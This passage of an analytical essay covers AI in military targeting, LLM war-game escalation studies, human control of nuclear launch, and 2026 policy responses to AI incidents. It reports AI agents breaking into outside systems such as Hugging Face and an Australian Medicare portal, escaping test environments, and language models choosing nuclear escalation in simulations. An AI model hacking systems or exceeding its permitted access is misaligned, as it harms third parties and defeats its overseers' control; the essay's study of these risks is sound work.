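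The evidence for faulty data is strong. Satellite images show the school inside the military compound in 2013, but by 2016 it had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

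There is also evidence of human haste. Three sources told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the Pentagon's own software had repeatedly warned that the intelligence was out of date. Two of them said senior commanders ignored these warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the physical evidence.

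The case for blaming the AI is weaker. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base had probably been on a target list for years. Albergotti also argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because a web search or a comparison of old and new satellite images would have revealed the school.

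But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that if Maven received outdated data, the people who set it up had failed to configure it properly, since such platforms can flag old data and request newer images. On this view, the database can't be blamed separately from the AI platform. A recommendation can also look more trustworthy on a modern screen than in a file marked 2013, although nobody has published evidence that this happened in Minab.

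An accurate database would probably have prevented the strike even if commanders had hurried, and commanders could have prevented it despite the old data by heeding the warnings. The strike might still have happened without AI, because people had added the target long before. AI may have contributed indirectly by helping commanders attack so many places at once that careful checks seemed too slow. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

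### What investigators have published

The Pentagon began an independent investigation of the Iran school strike in March and interviewed people involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). The Pentagon had published none of its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reported. Central Command, which ran the war, had declined to say whether AI played a role, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

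In their September report, the UN experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, but they had received no reply to their requests for information and for meetings with US officials. Without the military's records, it is much harder for outsiders to establish what a commander saw on a screen than who died and what hit them.

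Secrecy doesn't necessarily stop the military itself from learning. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how the mistake happened. But the Pentagon has a poor recent record of acting on such lessons. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the crew followed the wrong car. A review recommended giving strike teams a "red team" to question their conclusions (Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021)).

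The Pentagon adopted the idea in a 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, and the Army held its first new red-team course a year later. The Pentagon's internal watchdog reported that seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 (DoD Inspector General, 2026). Officials then proposed large cuts. Hegseth announced no decision, but the Army stopped funding red-team instructors and a database of civilian-harm incidents, and many specialists left. A US official told NPR that Central Command had one person working on reducing civilian casualties when the Iran war began (Bowman and Brumfiel, 2026).

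A red team might not have saved the school, since commanders who ignored one warning could have ignored another. But the cuts show that a military can learn from a failure, start to fix it, and then lose much of that progress within five years.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

An older case had better results, though they also took a long time. Patriot, a US system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can select and fire at targets automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Between those incidents, a US F-16 attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

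The British inquiry, published in May 2004, found that Patriot had misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and the electronic signal that should have marked the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and no working link to the wider air-defence network.

Commanders changed their procedures within days. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot crews began keeping their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing, but the system could still fire automatically once the launchers were ready. On 2 April, a battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired and hit the F/A-18.

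In January 2005, 22 months after the first death, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly, as it had in training exercises before the war. It also found that the Army had taught crews to trust a largely automatic system. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing software, displays and training. In 2017 John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot crews for decades, was still arguing that they needed much better training to supervise the system.

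The task force also explained that rare faults matter in a large war. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions near 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

The US military had strong reasons to fix Patriot because the victims were its own pilots and those of an ally, which held its own inquiry and published the results. The children in Minab had no comparable influence over the Pentagon. But nine months of silence isn't unusual compared with the 2003 case, in which the first detailed public findings took 14 months.

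### How automation could widen a war

The errors in Minab and in the Patriot cases didn't spread. An error could start a much larger war if it reached people who had to decide quickly whether they were under attack. For example, a sensor might falsely detect a missile launch. Staff with no time to check the warning would pass it on, and leaders might put their forces on alert or strike first. The enemy would see only that response and could mistake it for the start of a real attack.

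In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov had only minutes, but that was enough to compare the warning with other evidence.

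AI could help someone in Petrov's position by assessing warnings faster. If leaders have 15 minutes to decide and analysts need eight of them to assess a warning, seven remain. Software that does the analysis in two minutes leaves 13. This helps only if armed forces use the extra time to think. Feldstein says militaries currently use AI targeting mainly to produce as many targets as possible, which suggests that they may act sooner instead.

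Automated systems on opposing sides could also react to each other. Suppose one side makes a threatening move of size 1, and each response is r times as large as the move before it. After n moves, the total is

1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1) = (1 − r^n)/(1 − r).

If each side responds half as strongly as it was provoked, the combined strength of all the moves never exceeds twice that of the first, and the crisis fades. If each side responds 10% more strongly than it was provoked, the total reaches about 16 times the strength of the first move after ten moves and more than 1,100 times after 50. When people take a day over each move, 50 moves last about seven weeks, and diplomats have time to intervene. Automated systems that take a minute per move would make the same 50 moves in under an hour.

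The sum is correct only if r stays constant. Commanders could program systems to make each response weaker than the provocation, or to pause after a few moves until a person approves the next one. But each side may worry that the enemy will exploit such a pause, so rivalry makes these limits harder to keep.

### War games between language models

Researchers have studied escalation by having language models play the leaders of countries in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes some of the first large experiments. Eight copies of the same model each led an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Another model described the results. The experiments covered five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in three scenarios: one neutral,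 one following an invasion and one following a cyberattack.

All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they often began arms races even when no conflict had started. They rarely used nuclear weapons, though GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, did so more often. These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly useful for comparison.

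Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added random accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen.

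| Outcome in Payne's games | Share of games |
|---|---|
| At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military targets | 95% (20 of 21) |
| At least one side threatened all-out nuclear attack | 76% (16 of 21) |
| All-out nuclear war | 14% (3 of 21) |

Gemini chose all-out war in one game, and accidents turned GPT-5.2's smaller attacks into all-out war in two others. No model surrendered or made any other concession on the ladder. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a fixed end and lost all of them. In games with a known deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and won 75 percent of the time.

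These percentages don't forecast how often real crises would turn nuclear. Payne designed the scenarios, the ladder and the accidents, and different rules could produce very different rates. The models faced no real consequences for losing and may have detected that the crises were simulated. They were also trained on novels and strategy books, in which crises often escalate because escalation is dramatic. If we treat the 21 games as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for tactical nuclear use runs from 76 to almost 100 percent, but it applies only to these models under these rules.

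The games also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. People in war games know that nobody will die, so even a model that matched the experts perfectly wouldn't show what a president would do in a real crisis.

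No government has announced plans to let a language model decide on a nuclear strike, so the experiments are more relevant to using models as advisers. A model that recommends restraint in one conversation and a nuclear strike in another because someone mentioned a deadline would be dangerous in a real crisis, when deadlines are common. Armed forces can test a model for this before they use it, and they could start with Payne's method.

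### Human control of nuclear launch

The main public commitments concern the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping people in control of that decision. Under a US law of December 2024, AI shouldn't compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 added China, but it was a political statement with no means of checking compliance. Russia has made no comparable joint commitment with the United States.

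These commitments don't prohibit AI from analysing early warnings, recommending responses or choosing conventional targets near an enemy's nuclear forces. The US policy of 2022 is the broadest, since it also requires a person in the loop for actions "critical to informing" the president's decision. A person can meet that requirement by approving an AI system's analysis without understanding how the system produced it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

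Leaving the decision to a human may not offer much protection if the warning is wrong. Suppose a system always detects a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. In peacetime, when the daily chance of attack might be one in a million, an alarm is only about 9 percent likely to be real. In a severe crisis, when that chance might be one in 1,000, the same alarm is 99 percent likely to be real. Leaders would therefore be most inclined to believe a false alarm in a crisis, when acting on it is most dangerous.

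Separate sources of evidence help only if people can see when the sources conflict. Petrov knew that the radar hadn't confirmed the satellite's warning. He might not have known this if an AI system had combined the radar and satellite data into one estimate of the danger. A useful commitment on early warning would therefore require systems to display conflicting evidence and give people a minimum time to examine it. Other countries would find the commitment hard to verify, but each government would have its own reasons to adopt it.

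### What combat can teach

War exposes some faults quickly. The analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had learned to jam its guidance. Excalibur isn't an AI system, but enemies also look for ways to fool AI weapons. Soldiers notice when their weapons miss and have good reason to demand a fix.

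Military users have less reason to report a fault when it harms someone else, just as customers have less reason to leave a company when its product harms outsiders. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. A force that counts the targets it hits but doesn't investigate who was there could fight a whole war without discovering that its data was wrong.

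A military that learns from its errors may still share little of what it learns. Just Security points out that credible investigations help armed forces correct the practices that lead to errors. But publishing the results can show an enemy how to defeat a system, so commanders have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. They could still describe a type of failure, such as an ignored warning about old data, without revealing how to jam a missile.

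Nuclear forces have to learn from near misses, because lessons from a nuclear war would come too late. In November 1979, a training program made US warning screens show a large Soviet attack. The United States then built a separate site for such tests to keep them off the live system. This improvement corrected only one source of false alarms, and a failed computer chip caused more in June 1980.

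A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that a new system is safe. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. By the 95 percent bound used earlier, the 77 years since then without nuclear war are consistent with an annual risk of up to about 4 percent. Five years without a disaster under a new AI warning system would be consistent with an annual risk of up to 45 percent. Armed forces can learn more by inserting false warnings into realistic exercises and recording how often staff catch them, preferably without identifying the false warnings to the staff or the AI beforehand.

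## How visible incidents change laws and company rules

Armed forces can keep most of their near misses secret, but it is harder for a company to hide that its AI broke into somebody else's computers. People who favour deployment see this visibility as a benefit, because if the public and governments see AI fail while the damage is still small, they can demand better rules before a much worse failure.

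The events of 2026 are the best test of this argument so far. Incidents became public from July onwards, and several political changes followed, some of which had other causes. An incident is more likely to have caused a change if the change began after the news came out and the new rule addresses the kind of failure that happened.

Public deployment also only partly explains why these failures became visible. People heard about many of them because agents in training or testing had reached outsiders' systems, or because the companies disclosed them.

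### Changes that began before the incidents

The US government had started to take more interest in safety by the spring. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that the Commerce Department had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, a "sharp change" from the earlier policy of innovating quickly to beat China. In June, President Trump ordered officials to create a wider framework for reviewing frontier models. OpenAI didn't discover its agents' break-in at Hugging Face until July, so the discovery couldn't have prompted either step.

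A more likely cause is Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software flaws. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from before the summer's disclosures, that the model made the risks of AI undeniable. He was describing his own company's product, but the timing fits. Anthropic had given the model only to a small group of partners, so governments could see the danger without a general release.

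The same essay contains a good argument for gaining some experience before regulating. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under such rules, independent evaluators would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

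On 4 August, the leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework that Trump had ordered. This was about two weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The attack may have made the companies more willing to agree, but it didn't start the process. The framework is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it. This means outsiders can't check which models it covers or whether officials changed it after the attack.

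### Congress in September

The incidents probably had more influence on Congress. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

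Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call to slow AI development, that weekend. Talks were already in progress, so the essay can't have started them, but it drew more attention to them. At almost the same time, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that its developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Hyams, 2026, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*). The agent break-ins, the resignation and the essay were all in the news together, so nobody can say how much each one influenced senators.

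By 15 September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

None of this produced a law. Senators disagreed about how far to go, and Trump still opposed regulation. His adviser David Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). The main talks, led by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had stopped by 29 September. Cruz said a committee couldn't take up the bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

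That same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). We can infer little from this about how many senators would have voted for the bill. Nor did Cruz necessarily oppose every safety law, since he was negotiating a different one. Two months of public incidents had led senators to draft bills but had not brought them to a vote.

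### What the White House Accord requires

Also on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with leaders of the chipmaker Nvidia and of five AI developers: Meta, Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the Accord's four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
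2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Under the new rules, companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. This provision reflects the summer's incidents more clearly than any other, because it describes what the agents had done. The idea of using outside evaluators had a different origin, since Amodei had proposed mandatory third-party testing in June, before anyone knew about the break-ins.

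The board committee might have helped with one real failure. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to hide such warnings from a committee that hears directly from safety staff. But the committee could also decide, as the executives did, that the launch schedule mattered more.

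The Accord has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish the results of their audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire a demanding auditor or an easy one, and the public might not be able to tell which. The text allows for Congress to turn its four layers into law later.

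It also contains no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

### Whether the Accord will slow the race

Gan predicts that it won't, because each company has as much to gain as before by arriving first. Audits could lower the risk by making safety work more effective, but in Gan's model companies use part of the improvement to go faster. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and companies kept their original speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies would raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent.

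Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change this result, because each company would still set its own speed. Companies wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to slow down, since any of them could gain by breaking it. Gan notes that the signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and a private agreement among competitors to slow development would probably raise more. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid both problems.

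Gan's model describes how the Accord changes incentives. It doesn't measure how well auditors do their work, so a few good auditors could do more than it predicts without changing the incentives. For example, an auditor who discovered that an AI model was escaping its test environment could get a company to stop, as OpenAI did twice in August and September.

Defenders of the Accord can point out that the companies signed it about two weeks after Amodei's essay, whereas a treaty would have taken years, if it came at all. Although the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump turned down calls for closer cooperation. The Senate talks had stalled too, so the realistic alternative that autumn was no agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Accord "much better than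 nothing" and said more would be needed (Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

This defence is fair unless the Accord makes a stronger law less likely. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

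Even a short delay to a law could cancel the Accord's benefit. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a month, the Accord cuts it to 0.9 percent immediately, and a law would cut it to 0.5 percent. Suppose also that without the Accord, Congress would pass the law after a year. Over three years, the Accord lowers the total hazard only if it delays the law by less than three months. If Congress would never have passed the law, the Accord is an improvement.

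### Australia and the American elections

Australia's response is easier to trace to a particular incident. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

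This supports the argument that small failures can prompt action before large ones happen. It also exposes a weakness in the argument, because a government can't respond to a failure it hasn't heard about, and three months is a long time when models improve this quickly. Australia could require companies that operate there to report failures faster, but it has much less control over how fast an American company trains its next model.

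Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, wrote in early October that US AI industry leaders were preparing for a less friendly Congress under Democratic control. Democrats won both houses on 3 November. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

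Those concerns come mostly from ordinary deployment, not from runaway agents. Widespread use had made AI a political issue, but a law about children's chatbots does little to prevent an AI takeover. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation was much more likely after the election. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

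### What holds reform back

In 2025, technology executives and investors put more than $100 million into political groups that support AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Supporters of AI safeguards have organised too. Hyams, for example, is on the board of a political group that campaigns for them. Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly in November and the pro-safety groups did well, so money didn't decide the elections. It may have more effect on the details of a bill, which few voters follow.

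Fear of China also influences people outside the industry. BanklessTimes' *David Sacks* (2026) reported in June that Sacks thought too much regulation could make the United States lose its narrow lead. Hyams replies that the two countries should treat safety as a shared priority, and that the push to accelerate is the greater threat. Amodei partly agrees with both. He wants to slow down, but he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An incident can strengthen either position. If an agent breaks into a well-defended network, one official may conclude that AI is out of control, and another that the country must have the best version before its rivals do.

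People may also get used to small failures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed all seven crew members. Engineers had found damage to the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those shuttles returned safely, NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

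AI companies could make the same mistake. OpenAI has published 19 incidents, none of them a catastrophe. By the 95 percent bound used earlier, the chance that the next similar incident will be a catastrophe could still be as high as 15 percent. The record therefore offers little reassurance, even if the next model is no more capable than the last. But the public may conclude that AI agents often misbehave and that it never matters much.

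Political reactions in 2026 show little sign so far that people are getting used to AI incidents, since concern rose during September as more incidents came out. How people react to the twentieth or fiftieth break-in will be a better test. Deployment could then reduce safety by exposing people to so many minor failures that a serious warning no longer stands out.

Agencies and businesses also become more dependent on AI as they use it more. On the morning of the Accord, Trump launched America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services. The greater this dependence, the more disruption a government causes by ordering a company to withdraw a model. Disruption is a weaker objection to limiting the speed of AI development, because customers could keep the models they already have. Investors who paid for rapid growth have the most to lose from such a limit, and there are many more of them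 since Anthropic's share sale.

### Whether companies ask for rules that suit themselves

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. His June proposal had included testing and a power to block models, but no speed limit. The summer's incidents may have changed his mind, but he also says everything is now happening faster, which would be a reason to slow down even if no agent had misbehaved.

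A speed limit would fill the gap Gan identifies in the Accord, but it would also suit Anthropic. Karpf argued in September that all of Amodei's proposals benefit his company, partly because they would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. Stokel-Walker (2026) adds in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

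The suspicion is reasonable. If complying with a law cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a quarter of the revenue of a startup that earns $200 million. A speed limit could also keep the current leader ahead by making it harder for others to catch up.

Karpf is most persuasive about the evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government places them in the bank and can fine it. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fraction of their pay will eventually want a job at Anthropic. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

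Sacks raises a different objection, that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approval. He also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But a company that slows down alone may achieve little, and liability is weakest when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

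A rule that serves the interests of the company proposing it can still make everyone safer. Amodei's June proposal also addresses some of the criticism. It would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt many small developers, and it calls for protection against political favouritism. The evaluator could be a government agency, and the government could use the law to block Anthropic's own models, so Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is too strong.

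Without settling Amodei's motives, legislators can keep the parts of the law that lower risk and change the parts that mainly protect large companies, for example by having the government choose and pay the evaluators. If Anthropic kept supporting the law after changes that left it with less money or control, the charge of self-interest would be much weaker.
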